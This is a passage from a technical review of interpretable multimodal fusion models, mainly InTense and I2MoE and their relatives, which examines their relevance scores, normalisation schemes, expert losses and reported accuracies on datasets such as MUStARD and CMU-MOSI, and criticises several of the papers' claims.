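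Varshneya and colleagues also test an additive version without products, called Multiple Neural Learning (MNL). The name refers to multiple kernel learning, an older method that assigns weights to predefined measures of similarity, for example one for text and one for images. MNL learns the features as well as the weights.

Both versions derive relevance from the norm of each block, written ‖w_I‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. During training, a penalty on these norms discourages the model from using blocks it does not need. A setting *p* determines the exact form of the penalty. At *p* = 1, the value in all the published experiments, the penalty and the relevance scores are

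penalty = Λ (Σ_I ‖w_I‖)²
relevance of I = ‖w_I‖ / Σ_J ‖w_J‖

with Λ setting the strength of the penalty. If three blocks have norms of 3, 1 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

These formulas follow from a training problem that gives each block an importance β. The model multiplies the block's output by √β, the importances cannot be negative, and at *p* = 1 their sum is at most 1. Absorbing √β into the weights turns the ordinary penalty on squared weights into Σ ‖w‖²/β. The best importances minimize this penalty.

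For norms of 3, 1 and 1, equal importances of 1/3 would give 27 + 3 + 3 = 33. Importances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 15 + 5 + 5 = 25, which is the minimum and equals the square of the summed norms. Varshneya and colleagues prove the general result as their Theorem 1:

β_I = ‖w_I‖^(2/(p+1)) / (Σ_J ‖w_J‖^(2p/(p+1)))^(1/p)

A larger *p* makes the scores more equal. At *p* = 3, the same norms would make the largest score 1.7 times the others, instead of 3 times. The theorem shows that the scores solve the original training problem, but not that a block with a high score has a large effect on predictions, because that effect also depends on the size and content of the features.

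### The bias toward higher-order products

With this penalty, the model can use products of modalities where single modalities would be enough. Suppose the correct output is *t* + *v*, the sum of a text feature and a video feature. With separate blocks for text and video, each block needs one weight of 1, so the norms add up to 2.

Suppose each encoder also outputs a constant 1, which it can easily learn to do. The product of the two vectors then contains *t* × 1 and 1 × *v*. Two weights of 1 in the product's block give the same output, but the block's norm is only √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The penalty squares the total norm, so it falls from 4Λ to 2Λ.

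Training therefore favours the product, which would receive a relevance of 1 while text and video receive 0, although the function contains no interaction. Varshneya and colleagues call this higher-order interaction bias. The difference in penalty grows with the number of terms. For a sum of three single-modality features, the penalty is 3 in separate blocks and √3, or about 1.73, inside the triple's block.

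The scale of the features can add to the bias. If all encoders output numbers ten times as large, a single feature has the same effect with a tenth of its former weight, a product of two with a hundredth, and a product of three with a thousandth. The norms of the higher-order blocks then become tiny, which makes the penalty for using them tiny too and can make their scores misleadingly low. Without normalisation, a relevance score therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of units.

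### Vector-wise normalisation

Varshneya and colleagues address both problems with vector-wise batch normalisation (VBN). For each modality, VBN works on a small batch of training examples:

1. It computes the average of every component of the vector over the batch and subtracts it.
2. It computes the average squared length of the resulting vectors.
3. It divides the vectors by the square root of that number, so their average squared length becomes 1.

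For instance, a batch of two examples with vectors (1, 2) and (1, 6) has the average (1, 4). Subtracting it gives (0, −2) and (0, 2). The average squared length is now 4, and dividing by its square root, 2, gives (0, −1) and (0, 1). The first component was 1 in both examples and is now zero, so multiplying it by another modality's feature gives zero instead of a copy of that feature.

Standard batch normalisation scales each component separately and then usually applies a learned scale and shift. VBN leaves out the learned scale and shift, which could bring a constant back. For a pair of modalities, InTense applies VBN to both vectors, multiplies them, and applies VBN again to the product.

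### When two modalities cancel out

Subtracting averages is not always enough with three modalities. Suppose the voice feature is 1 for a cheerful tone and −1 for a sad one, with both equally common. The face feature always matches the voice feature, and the words vary independently of both. Each feature averages zero, so VBN leaves no constants.

But voice times face is always 1, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1, so the product of words, voice and face equals the words feature in every clip. Normalising the product of words and voice before multiplying by the face doesn't help, since that product already has an average of zero. A weight on the three-way product would look like a trimodal interaction, even though the product contains only information from the words.

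Varshneya and colleagues correct for this with iterative batch normalisation (IterBN). Write *m₂₃* for the average of f₂f₃ over the data, and likewise for the other products. For three features that already have an average of zero, the corrected triple is

f̂₁₂₃ = f₁f₂f₃ − m₁₂f₃ − m₁₃f₂ − m₂₃f₁ − m₁₂₃

In the example, m₂₃ is 1 and the other averages are zero, so the formula gives f₁ − f₁ = 0 and the false triple disappears. When the features are vectors, InTense applies the correction to every entry of their product, then divides the whole product by its typical size, as in VBN.

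This last division can amplify noise. In real clips, voice and face would agree only most of the time, so the correction would leave a small remainder. Dividing by its typical size makes the remainder as large as any other block, even if it is mostly noise.

Theorem 2 in the paper applies to any smaller set of modalities, including the empty set. It states that, after the correction, the terms multiplying that set's product in the formula have a combined average of zero. For f₁, these terms are f₂f₃ − m₂₃, and their average is zero because m₂₃ is the average of f₂f₃. For f₁f₂, the only remaining factor is f₃, which also has an average of zero.

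### What zero averages do not rule out

Varshneya and colleagues conclude from this theorem that a higher-order block cannot learn a linear combination of lower-order features. This holds if the modalities are independent but can fail otherwise. Suppose the words and the voice contain the same feature *f*, which equals 2 in a third of the clips and −1 in the rest. Its average is zero, and the average of the product *f*² is 2. For both values, *f*² = *f* + 2, so subtracting the average from the product leaves *f* itself, which is a lower-order feature.

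| Share of clips | Words | Voice | Product | Corrected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two thirds | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The corrected product equals *f* in every clip. It meets all the conditions of Theorem 2, because its average is zero and so are the averages of the two features being multiplied. Yet the block for the pair contains exactly the information in the words alone.

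A similar problem remains when features have more than two values. If *f* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the corrected product is f² − 2/3, which is no longer linear in *f* but still depends on only one modality. It measures the strength of the emotion but not its direction, and a text encoder could learn that from the words.

The functional ANOVA is stricter and requires an interaction to average to zero along each of its inputs. The corrected product in the table violates this rule because it averages 2 over the clips where the words feature is 2.

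For independent modalities, the products in InTense also satisfy the stricter rule. But people's words, voices and faces often express the same feeling, so the difference is likely to matter in practice. Varshneya and colleagues compared the accuracy of InTense and MRO but did not apply Wörtwein and colleagues' measure of leakage, which could show how much the difference matters.

### Tests with known answers

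Varshneya and colleagues first tested the scores on SynthGene, an artificial dataset of 10,000 examples. Each example has ten modalities, each a string of 100 letters drawn at random from A, C, G and T. One seven-letter sequence marks positive examples and another marks negative ones. The sequence for the correct class appears in the seventh modality with probability 0.5, in the fourth with 0.3 and in the second with 0.2. The other seven modalities contain no information about the label.

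If a model read only one of the three informative modalities, looked for the sequences and guessed when it found neither, it would be right about 75, 65 or 60 per cent of the time, depending on the modality. The relevance scores ranked these modalities in the same order and were very low for the other seven. The test is fairly easy because predicting the label requires no interactions between modalities. Judging by its name, the script listed for the experiment also trains the additive version, so the result does not show whether products would have dominated the scores.

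The harder test, SynthGene-tri, has three modalities. The label depends on whether exactly one of the first two contains a certain sequence (an exclusive-or), and the third is irrelevant. InTense correctly gave a high score only to the product of the first two modalities, while Multimodal Routing gave its highest score to the combination of all three.

The comparison favours InTense less than it appears to, because the two sets of scores measure different things. For routing, Varshneya and colleagues averaged the coefficients over the dataset and rescaled them to add up to one. Since each feature's routing coefficients sum to one across the labels, the uneven scores are probably for a single label, and they do not prove that the routing model relied on the triple for its predictions.

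Another experiment on the same data compared InTense with a version that used VBN without the iterative correction. The simpler version gave higher relevance to the triple, while the full version gave higher relevance to the correct pair. Normalisation clearly affects the scores, but it is unclear why VBN alone failed. The third modality is random, so removing the average of its features should have prevented the triple from repeating the pair's information. The simpler version may have normalised only the finished products, leaving constants in the features that went into them.

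In SynthGene-tri, the irrelevant modality never agrees with another one the way voice and face do in the earlier example, so the experiment doesn't test the situation that Varshneya and colleagues designed the correction for. A better test would use modalities that share information and a label that depends on only one of them.

### Accuracy against MulT

On real data, Varshneya and colleagues trained every model ten times from different random starts. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

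| Dataset | Tensor Fusion Network | Routing | MRO | MNL (additive) | InTense | MulT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | 62.1 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| CMU-MOSI | 74.4 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| UR-FUNNY | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 66.2 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 79.4 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.1 |

InTense beat routing and MRO on all four datasets and on two others, one of spoken and handwritten digits and one of app screen designs. MulT beat InTense on those four datasets, by 1.6 points on MUStARD, 3.0 on CMU-MOSI, 1.1 on UR-FUNNY and 0.6 on CMU-MOSEI.

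Varshneya and colleagues write that their models are within 2 per cent of MulT, but this is true only if one picks the better of the two models, InTense and MNL, for each dataset. InTense trails MulT by more than 2 per cent on CMU-MOSI. MNL comes within 1.9 points there but falls 3.8 points short on MUStARD and 2.8 on UR-FUNNY. Varshneya and colleagues also describe InTense as setting a new state of the art on MUStARD, although MulT scored higher in their own appendix.

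The Tensor Fusion Network's results suggest that having all the products does not guarantee good performance. The network did worse than InTense on every dataset, and worse than joining the three vectors on every dataset except CMU-MOSEI. In 2017, Zadeh and colleagues had found that it did better than joining the vectors on CMU-MOSI. InTense reduces each vector to eight numbers before multiplying, so a pair has only 64 products and a triple would have 512, compared with 131,072 in the Tensor Fusion Network.

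### Whether the products improve accuracy

InTense differs from MNL mainly by including products of modalities, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of what the products add. InTense was 2.2 points better on MUStARD, 1.7 on UR-FUNNY and 1.0 on CMU-MOSEI, but 1.1 points worse on CMU-MOSI. Varshneya and colleagues suggest that MNL, the additive model, may have benefited from the small size of CMU-MOSI, but the products helped on MUStARD, which is even smaller.

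The estimate also depends on the encoders. The main results use recurrent networks, which read a clip step by step. When Varshneya and colleagues replaced them with transformers, InTense's advantage over the additive model on UR-FUNNY shrank to 0.2 points, because the additive model improved more. On CMU-MOSI, InTense went from 1.1 points behind to 1.3 points ahead. Its advantage stayed at about 2 points on MUStARD and 1 point on CMU-MOSEI.

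On MUStARD, 2 points would amount to 14 clips even if the test set included the whole dataset. Hessel and Lee's objection to comparing separately trained models also applies here. Removing the product's term from a trained InTense model would be a more direct test, but Varshneya and colleagues did not report it on the real datasets.

### One interaction in the best models

In principle, InTense can score three single modalities, three pairs and a triple. A chart in the paper shows all seven for MUStARD, CMU-MOSI, UR-FUNNY and CMU-MOSEI. But the appendix lists the settings that gave the best results, and on every one of these datasets they include only one product, that of the first and third modalities. If the numbering follows the order in the chart, these are video and text. (For UR-FUNNY, the published command uses the second and third modalities instead.)

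A model with these settings has no weights for the other two pairs or for the triple, so it cannot assign them any relevance. The seven scores in the chart must therefore come from models with other settings, whose accuracy the paper does not give. The reported accuracy applies to a model with one selected pair and does not show how well a model performs when it has to determine the relevance of every possible interaction.

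This also means the iterative correction probably contributed nothing to the reported accuracy. With only one pair, the scheme just requires normalising both vectors and their product. The correction for three modalities matters only if the model includes a triple.

### How important are interactions for sarcasm?

The paper illustrates interactions mainly with InTense's scores for MUStARD. In one example, a speaker smirks and says "Oh my god! You almost gave me a heart attack" in an animated tone. Varshneya and colleagues argue that the anxious words and the happy face would add up to something neutral, and that only the combination reveals the sarcasm. They conclude from the scores that interactions are crucial for detecting sarcasm, and that MUStARD is the only one of the four datasets where text is not the most important component.

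The appendix gives a different impression. It compares relevance scores for the single modalities with the accuracy of models that received only one modality:

| Dataset | Text: accuracy (%) | Text: score | Audio: accuracy (%) | Audio: score | Video: accuracy (%) | Video: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | 68.6 | 0.78 | 64.9 | 0.07 | 65.7 | 0.16 |
| CMU-MOSI | 74.2 | 0.75 | 65.5 | 0.11 | 66.3 | 0.14 |
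| UR-FUNNY | 58.3 | 0.77 | 57.2 | 0.15 | 57.3 | 0.07 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 78.8 | 0.85 | 66.4 | 0.05 | 67.2 | 0.10 |

On MUStARD, text scores 0.78, about the same as on the other datasets. The three scores in each row add up to one, apart from rounding, so nothing is left for interactions. These scores may come from the additive version, or Varshneya and colleagues may have rescaled them after leaving out the products. The chart with seven components has a scale that ends at 0.5, so its text scores must be lower.

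Both statements could be true if the scores were rescaled, because text could receive most of the relevance that goes to single modalities while a product receives more than text. But the accuracies give little reason to call interactions crucial. The text-only model was right 68.6 per cent of the time, one point less than InTense and 1.2 points more than the additive model with all three modalities. However, Liang and colleagues estimated considerable synergy in MUStARD, so the data may contain more information in combinations of modalities than these models use.

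Text has both the highest relevance score and the highest accuracy in every row of the table, which Varshneya and colleagues present as evidence that the two measures correlate. On UR-FUNNY, however, the accuracies are almost equal, while the relevance score for text is five times that for audio and eleven times that for video. Audio also has twice the score of video despite a slightly lower accuracy.

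Part of the imbalance could come from the size of the vectors. In the listed settings for MUStARD, CMU-MOSI and UR-FUNNY, two modalities have vectors of 64 numbers and the third, presumably text, has vectors of 768. VBN sets the average squared length of each vector to 1, regardless of its size. If a vector's variation were spread evenly over its components, the text block would need a norm of √768, or about 27.7, to change the output as much as a 64-number block with a norm of 8. Text would then receive about 3.5 times the relevance for the same effect. The penalty encourages encoders to concentrate on a few useful directions, which would reduce this distortion, but the published results don't show by how much.

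Measurements on another recent model suggest that interactions play a small part on three of these datasets. Dai and colleagues designed a training method to preserve interactions. It averages the products of the three modalities' vectors over a batch, compresses the resulting tensor, and penalises the model if a single entry dominates. Even with this penalty, interactions accounted for only 9.3 per cent of the model's behaviour on UR-FUNNY, 9.9 per cent on CMU-MOSI and 1.5 per cent on CMU-MOSEI, as measured by InterSHAP. Without it, the shares were 7.8, 6.8 and 1.4 per cent, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The figures can't establish how much InTense relies on interactions, because they come from a different model and don't include MUStARD with all three modalities.

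### Scores for the model, not for a clip

InTense's relevance scores are all global, because they depend only on the weights of the last layer, which stay the same for every clip after training. Varshneya and colleagues print a pie chart of scores beside the heart-attack clip, but the same model would produce the same chart for a sincere remark. Like the weights plotted for Multimodal Routing, the norms also have no sign.

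The model already computes the terms needed to explain a single clip's prediction. Each term w_I · f_I is the signed contribution of a modality or product, and the output is exactly the sum of these terms plus the constant *b*. These contributions can differ greatly from the global relevance scores. For example, if text has a relevance of 0.6 but a clip's text features equal their averages, normalisation turns those features into zeros, and the text term adds nothing to that clip's prediction.

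## I2MoE: separate experts for unique, redundant and synergistic information

Xin and colleagues introduced I2MoE (Interpretable Multimodal Interaction-aware Mixture of Experts) in 2025. It divides a model by type of information, whereas MRO and InTense give each combination of modalities its own component. For words and voice, I2MoE has one component for information unique to words, one for information unique to voice, one for redundant information and one for synergistic information.

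A mixture of experts combines the outputs of several networks, using weights that a separate small network computes for each input. In an ordinary mixture, the experts have no assigned roles. They start with different random parameters and learn to behave differently during training, and it can be hard to describe what each one does. I2MoE adds training losses that push each expert towards a named role.

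### MMoE, the forerunner

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *MMoE*, had already trained one expert per type of information. They published the final version in 2024. Their method sorts the data before it trains any experts:

1. One pretrained model predicts the label from the text alone, and another predicts it from the image alone.
2. Yu and colleagues compare both predictions with the correct label. An example counts as redundant if both are right, unique if only one is right, and synergistic if neither is right.
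3. They fine-tune one copy of a model on each group.
4. For a new example, the correct label is unknown. A classifier therefore estimates which group the example belongs to, and its estimates weight the three experts' outputs.

On MUStARD, this raised the F1 of Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, from 65.4 to 72.3. On UR-FUNNY, the gains were about one point at most, and one model got worse. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, three experts did worse than a single model.

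Yu and colleagues also found that existing models perform poorly on synergistic examples. On MMSD2.0, a sarcasm dataset of images with text, the model ALBEF had an F1 of 88.7 on redundant examples, 76.0 on unique ones and 24.4 on synergistic ones. But this result is partly circular because of how the examples were sorted. With yes-or-no labels, the synergistic group is exactly the examples that both single-modality models got wrong, so it also includes ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

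An expert trained only on that group can do well there by contradicting whatever the text suggests. Choosing when to use that expert requires knowing that the text is misleading, which is most of the task. When the test examples were sorted perfectly, ALBEF with three experts reached an F1 of 56.9 on MUStARD, compared with 49.0 when the trained classifier sorted them and 47.9 for a single ALBEF. Yu and colleagues conclude that the classifier is the main bottleneck. But perfect sorting requires the correct labels and can reveal them. If both single-modality models predict "sincere" and the example belongs to the synergistic group, the correct label must be "sarcastic".

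Yu and colleagues also tested whether the gains came only from combining three models. On UR-FUNNY, experts trained on the sorted groups had a loss of 0.585, compared with 0.694 for experts trained on random groups of the same size. However, this comparison counts only the best of the three experts for each example, chosen using the label. This favours experts that contradict one another, whether or not the model can identify the correct one.

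### How I2MoE trains its experts together

Xin and colleagues object that MMoE treats interactions as a matter of preprocessing. In I2MoE, the experts learn their roles and the task at the same time. With two modalities, the model works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each modality into a vector.
2. Four experts each receive both vectors. Every expert is a complete fusion model, such as MulT, with its own prediction head.
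3. A weighting network reads the same vectors and outputs a weight for each expert.
4. The final prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs: ŷ = Σ wᵢŷᵢ.

The experts have the same structure and inputs, and before training they differ only in their random weights. Their names (unique, redundant and synergistic) are therefore based entirely on the training loss.

To compute that loss, the model runs every expert again for each modality, with random numbers in place of that modality's vector. It then compares the new outputs with the expert's output on the complete clip:

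- The words expert should give a similar output when noise replaces the voice, and a different one when noise replaces the words.
- The voice expert should do the reverse.
- The synergy expert should give a different output in both cases.
- The redundancy expert should give a similar output in both cases.

For classification, the words and voice experts are each trained with a triplet margin loss, max(0, d₁ − d₂ + m). Here d₁ is the distance between the expert's normal output and its output when noise replaces the other modality, d₂ is the same distance when noise replaces the expert's own modality, and m is a fixed margin.

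The synergy expert's loss is the average cosine similarity between its normal output and the two altered ones. This similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The redundancy expert's loss is one minus the average similarity. The complete training loss is

task loss + λ × (average of the experts' interaction losses)

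where λ sets the strength of the interaction losses.

### One clip, four experts

Take a compliment in a flat voice, and let every expert output two scores, one for "sincere" and one for "sarcastic". With a margin of 1, the losses might be:

| Expert | Complete clip | Noise for voice | Noise for words | Interaction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | max(0, 1 − 2 + 1) = 0 |
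| Voice | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | max(0, 1 − 2 + 1) = 0 |
| Synergy | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 |
| Redundancy | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |

The words expert has no penalty because its output changes more when it loses the words than when it loses the voice. If its two altered outputs were swapped, its loss would be 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The synergy expert has the lowest possible loss because it reverses its answer whenever either input is missing. The redundancy expert is penalized because its answer changes from "sincere" to "sarcastic" when noise replaces the words.

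Suppose the weighting network gives the four experts weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The weighted scores are then 0 for "sincere" and 0.9 for "sarcastic", so the probability of sarcasm is 71 per cent. The task loss compares only this final prediction with the correct label.

### What the losses leave open

The interaction losses compare an expert's outputs with one another, not with the label. Xin and colleagues argue in an appendix that these losses approximate the four amounts of the information decomposition, but the formulas they use there differ from the losses the model trains on, because they measure each expert's error against the correct label.

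This difference allows an expert to minimize the loss for its role without containing the right information, or any at all. A redundancy expert that gives the same output for every clip has a loss of zero, the best possible. A synergy expert reaches its minimum of −1 if it outputs (−1, 1) for every complete clip and (1, −1) whenever one of its inputs is noise. The task loss discourages such useless experts, but the weighting network can reduce the damage by giving them little weight.

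The experts' names can be misleading even if the experts are useful. A words expert that depends only on the words satisfies its loss even when the voice carries the same information, so its contribution is unimodal but may be unique or redundant. The synergy expert need not contain an interaction either, because an expert that adds a words score to a voice score can also change its output when either is missing.

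With more modalities, I2MoE has one expert for each modality, one for synergy and one for redundancy. Four modalities need six experts, whereas a separate component for every modality and combination would require 15. But the single synergy expert then covers six pairs, four triples and the combination of all four. Its weight cannot show which of these combinations mattered.

The loss also discourages the synergy expert from learning an interaction of only two modalities. Suppose the expert responds to a mismatch between words and voice, whatever the face shows. Replacing the face with noise then leaves its output unchanged, so the similarity between the two outputs is 1. Even if the other two similarities are −1, the average is −0.33 instead of −1. Training therefore pushes the expert to depend on the face as well.

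*PathMoE* (2026) uses this design to classify brain tumours in children from tissue images, pathology reports and graphs of cell nuclei. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), the model's weights attributed corrected diagnoses to particular interactions, and neuropathologists found these attributions clinically plausible. But the model has only one synergy expert for all three modalities, so the weights cannot distinguish an interaction between image and report from one between image and cell graph. *PRISM* (2026) uses the same four roles for recommendations, and *IMEX-FND* (2026) uses similar ones to detect fake news.

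### Results with MulT as the fusion model

Xin and colleagues tested I2MoE on five datasets. ADNI contains brain scans, genetic data, clinical records and laboratory measurements for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. MIMIC contains hospital records for predicting death within a year, and IMDB contains film posters and plot summaries for predicting genres. ENRICO contains screenshots and layout diagrams of Android apps for identifying the type of screen. The fifth dataset is CMU-MOSI. The table compares MulT alone with I2MoE with MulT models as its experts. Figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

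| Dataset | Measure | MulT | I2MoE with MulT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | Accuracy (%) | 59.57 ± 0.66 | 65.08 ± 1.52 |
| MIMIC | Accuracy (%) | 72.42 ± 2.53 | 69.78 ± 0.91 |
| MIMIC | AUC | 68.79 ± 3.34 | 68.81 ± 0.99 |
| IMDB | F1, all decisions pooled | 59.68 ± 0.19 | 61.00 ± 0.44 |
| CMU-MOSI | Accuracy (%) | 68.80 ± 0.78 | 71.91 ± 2.20 |
| ENRICO | Accuracy (%) | 47.37 ± 1.82 | 48.22 ± 1.61 |

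The gain is large compared with the variation between runs on ADNI, but not on ENRICO. On MIMIC, accuracy fell by 2.6 points and AUC did not change. With a different fusion model, MoE++, I2MoE lowered accuracy on MIMIC by 11.8 points while raising AUC by 0.65. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being imbalanced and I2MoE favouring the larger class less.

Low-rank fusion, a compressed form of tensor fusion, reached 76.63 per cent on CMU-MOSI, well above both MulT and I2MoE with MulT. I2MoE reached at most 76.14 per cent with any fusion model. MulT was also a weak baseline here. Varshneya and colleagues obtained 82.7 per cent with it on the same dataset, using a different set-up.

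### Parameters and ablations

I2MoE contains a full fusion model for every expert, so it had four to six times as many parameters as MulT. On ADNI, it had 6.7 million parameters, compared with 1.1 million for MulT. Xin and colleagues did not report results for a MulT model enlarged to the same size, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the extra parameters.

The closest substitute is a version of I2MoE that keeps all the experts but drops the interaction loss. Xin and colleagues tested it along with four other changes:

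| Version | ADNI (%) | CMU-MOSI (%) | ENRICO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I2MoE | 65.08 | 71.91 | 48.22 |
| No interaction loss | 58.73 | 69.49 | 47.63 |
| Interaction loss on internal vectors, not outputs | 58.17 | 69.68 | 47.50 |
| Same expert weights for every example | 59.29 | 68.46 | 47.49 |
| Only two modalities replaced per example | 59.76 | 69.89 | 46.92 |
| Only synergy and redundancy experts | 56.77 | 70.12 | 47.49 |
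| MulT alone | 59.57 | 68.80 | 47.37 |

(The discussion in the paper swaps the figures for the versions with the same weights and with two replaced modalities, so it is unclear which row belongs to which.)

Without the interaction loss, I2MoE did slightly worse on ADNI than plain MulT, despite having about six times as many parameters, so the extra parameters alone do not explain its gain on that dataset. On CMU-MOSI, the loss improved results by 2.4 points, but the full model's results varied by 2.2 points between runs. Xin and colleagues set the loss's weight, λ, to only 0.005 on CMU-MOSI, compared with 0.5 on ADNI, IMDB and ENRICO, so training only weakly enforced the experts' separate roles.

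The ENRICO column suggests how much results vary by chance. ENRICO has only two modalities, so replacing two per example should be the same as the full procedure, but accuracy was 0.7 or 1.3 points lower, depending on which row is correct. The other changes lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 0.6 to 1.3 points.

On ADNI, each of the five changes removed all or nearly all of the gain over MulT. Replacing modalities with zeros or average vectors instead of random numbers had the same effect, lowering accuracy to 59.5 and 59.9 per cent respectively. Xin and colleagues prefer random numbers because other replacements might preserve some of the missing modality's information, but a vector of zeros contains no information about a patient either. The random numbers may help in another way, for instance by making some experts less sensitive to noise. If so, the gain would not show that the experts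 had specialised as intended. On ENRICO, both alternatives did better than random numbers.

### Weights, disagreements and human ratings

Users can explain a single I2MoE prediction by looking at each expert's output, its weight and the product of the two. Xin and colleagues plot all three for an animated film. The image and redundancy experts have positive scores for the genre "animation" and receive high weights, while the synergy expert has a negative score. Unlike the plots for Multimodal Routing, these products show both the sign and the size of each contribution.

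The weights alone can mislead because they don't show which way each expert moves the prediction. In the sarcasm example, the words and voice experts both have a weight of 0.2, but the words expert moves the balance 0.4 towards "sincere" and the voice expert moves it 0.4 towards "sarcastic". Xin and colleagues still use only the weights for the global explanation. On CMU-MOSI, the best single expert came within 0.6 points of the full model's accuracy, so the others added little, but Xin and colleagues conclude that all experts contribute equally because the weights are spread evenly.

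A setting called temperature also affects how even the weights are. If the weighting network gives two experts scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 produces weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while a temperature of 2 produces 0.73 and 0.27. With MulT, Xin and colleagues used a temperature of 1 on ADNI and 2 on the other datasets, so the ADNI weights are not directly comparable with the rest.

As evidence that the experts differ, Xin and colleagues report how often they disagree. Their figures also show how accurate the model is in each case:

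| Dataset | Experts disagree (% of test examples) | Correct when they disagree (%) | Correct when they agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 81.1 | 60 | 87 |
| MIMIC | 84.9 | 75 | 42 |
| IMDB | 99.99 | 16 | – |
| CMU-MOSI | 59.8 | 63 | 85 |
| ENRICO | 98.3 | 48 | 80 |

Experts often disagree on IMDB partly because they count as agreeing only if they all make the same decision about each of 23 genres. Networks that start from different random weights would also disagree to some extent, so the disagreement rates would need to be compared with those for I2MoE without the interaction loss. On MIMIC, unanimous predictions were wrong more often than right, although there are only two possible answers. Even if the experts differ, their disagreements don't show that each one captures the type of information it is named after.

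Xin and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate the expert weights for 20 films each. In 70.4 per cent of the 300 ratings, people said the weights mostly or completely made sense, while 19.7 per cent of ratings were neutral and 9.7 per cent were negative. These ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Showing people weights from a different film would have been a useful comparison, because many ways of dividing the weight between poster and plot may seem reasonable.

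### Experts for individual words and image patches

An expert's weight doesn't show which word interacted with which part of an image. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, address this with a feature-level version of I2MoE. The original compresses each modality into one vector before fusion, while the new version passes a separate vector for every word piece and image patch to the experts. It keeps the original roles and losses. To find interacting pairs in a trained model, Kim and colleagues proceed as follows:

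1. For each expert, they combine attention weights with gradients to score the importance of every word piece and patch. (A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change.)
2. They keep the most important ones in each modality and form pairs across modalities.
3. For each pair, they run the expert with both features, with either one, and with neither, while a random selection of other features stays visible.
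4. They average the results over several such selections.

The synergy score is the Shapley interaction index, which measures how far the joint effect of two features exceeds the sum of their separate effects. If the word "piano" alone raises the expert's score by 0.2, a patch showing a piano alone raises it by 0.3, and both together raise it by 1.5, the interaction for this selection of features is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.0.

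The redundancy score is high if either feature alone is almost as good as both together. It is the stronger feature's effect divided by one plus the gap between that effect and the pair's effect. If each feature alone adds 1.0 and both together add 1.1, the score is 1.0/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For the synergistic pair above, it is 0.3/(1 + 1.2), or about 0.14.

Kim and colleagues tested the scores by masking pairs of features, replacing both vectors with zeros. They selected the top 10 per cent of features by importance and formed all pairs across modalities. They then masked the 5 per cent of pairs with the highest interaction scores and, for comparison, an equal number of random pairs from the same pool. MMHS150K is a collection of tweets with images, labelled for hate speech.

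| Expert | Dataset and measure | No masking | Random pairs masked | Top-ranked pairs masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | IMDB, F1 | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| Synergy | ENRICO, accuracy | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| Synergy | MMHS150K, accuracy | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.1 |
| Redundancy | IMDB, F1 | 67.9 | 61.4 | 59.3 |
| Redundancy | ENRICO, accuracy | 54.8 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Redundancy | MMHS150K, accuracy | 70.0 | 68.4 | 67.5 |

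Masking the top-ranked pairs hurt performance more than masking random pairs in all six comparisons, but often not by much. For synergy on IMDB, masking random pairs lowered F1 by 10.9 points, and masking the top-ranked pairs lowered it by only one point more. The results come from one trained model per dataset, so they don't show how much the differences vary between runs.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the extra damage must come from interactions, because all the features were in the top 10 per cent by importance. But importance still varies within that group, and in another experiment they found that pairs of more important features tend to have higher interaction scores. The top-ranked pairs may therefore contain the features that matter most on their own, and masking a pair also removes each feature's separate contribution. Comparing pairs whose features are equally important would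 separate the two effects.

The new version scored higher than the original, with an F1 of 67.9 on IMDB, up from 60.3, and an accuracy of 51.3 per cent on ENRICO, up from 45.4. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from feature-level fusion, because the paper says in one place that both versions used the same encoders and in another that the original used its own.

### Whether the right expert gets the weight

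The same group later tested whether the experts' names match what they do. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) trained feature-level I2MoE on artificial two-modality data containing a known type of information, and measured the average weight of the matching expert. With four experts, equal weights would be 25 per cent each.

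| Where the label's information is | Weight of the matching expert (%) | With decorrelation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First modality only | 30.7 | 41.6 |
| Second modality only | 22.2 | 33.0 |
| Combination of both, as in an exclusive-or | 16.1 | 27.0 |
| Same signal in both modalities | 26.2 | 39.6 |

When the label depended on synergy, the synergy expert received less than an equal share of the weight. A user who relied on the weights to identify the types of information in the data would have reached the wrong conclusion. The synergy expert may still have contributed substantially, because an expert with a low weight can have a large output.

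As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose decorrelation, which penalizes the experts for having similar internal vectors. The penalty moved weight to the correct expert in all four cases, but the synergy expert still received barely more than an equal share of the weight.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the interaction loss makes explanations of individual features more faithful. On ENRICO, they replaced the features an explanation ranked highest with average values and measured how much the predicted class's score fell, compared with replacing random features. The interaction loss, which gives the experts their roles, did not improve the explanations by itself. The gap between the two drops was 16.5 without it and 13.2 with it. Adding decorrelation raised the gap to 29.1, with a standard deviation of 11.4 over three runs.

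### DAIN: choosing a few agents for each input

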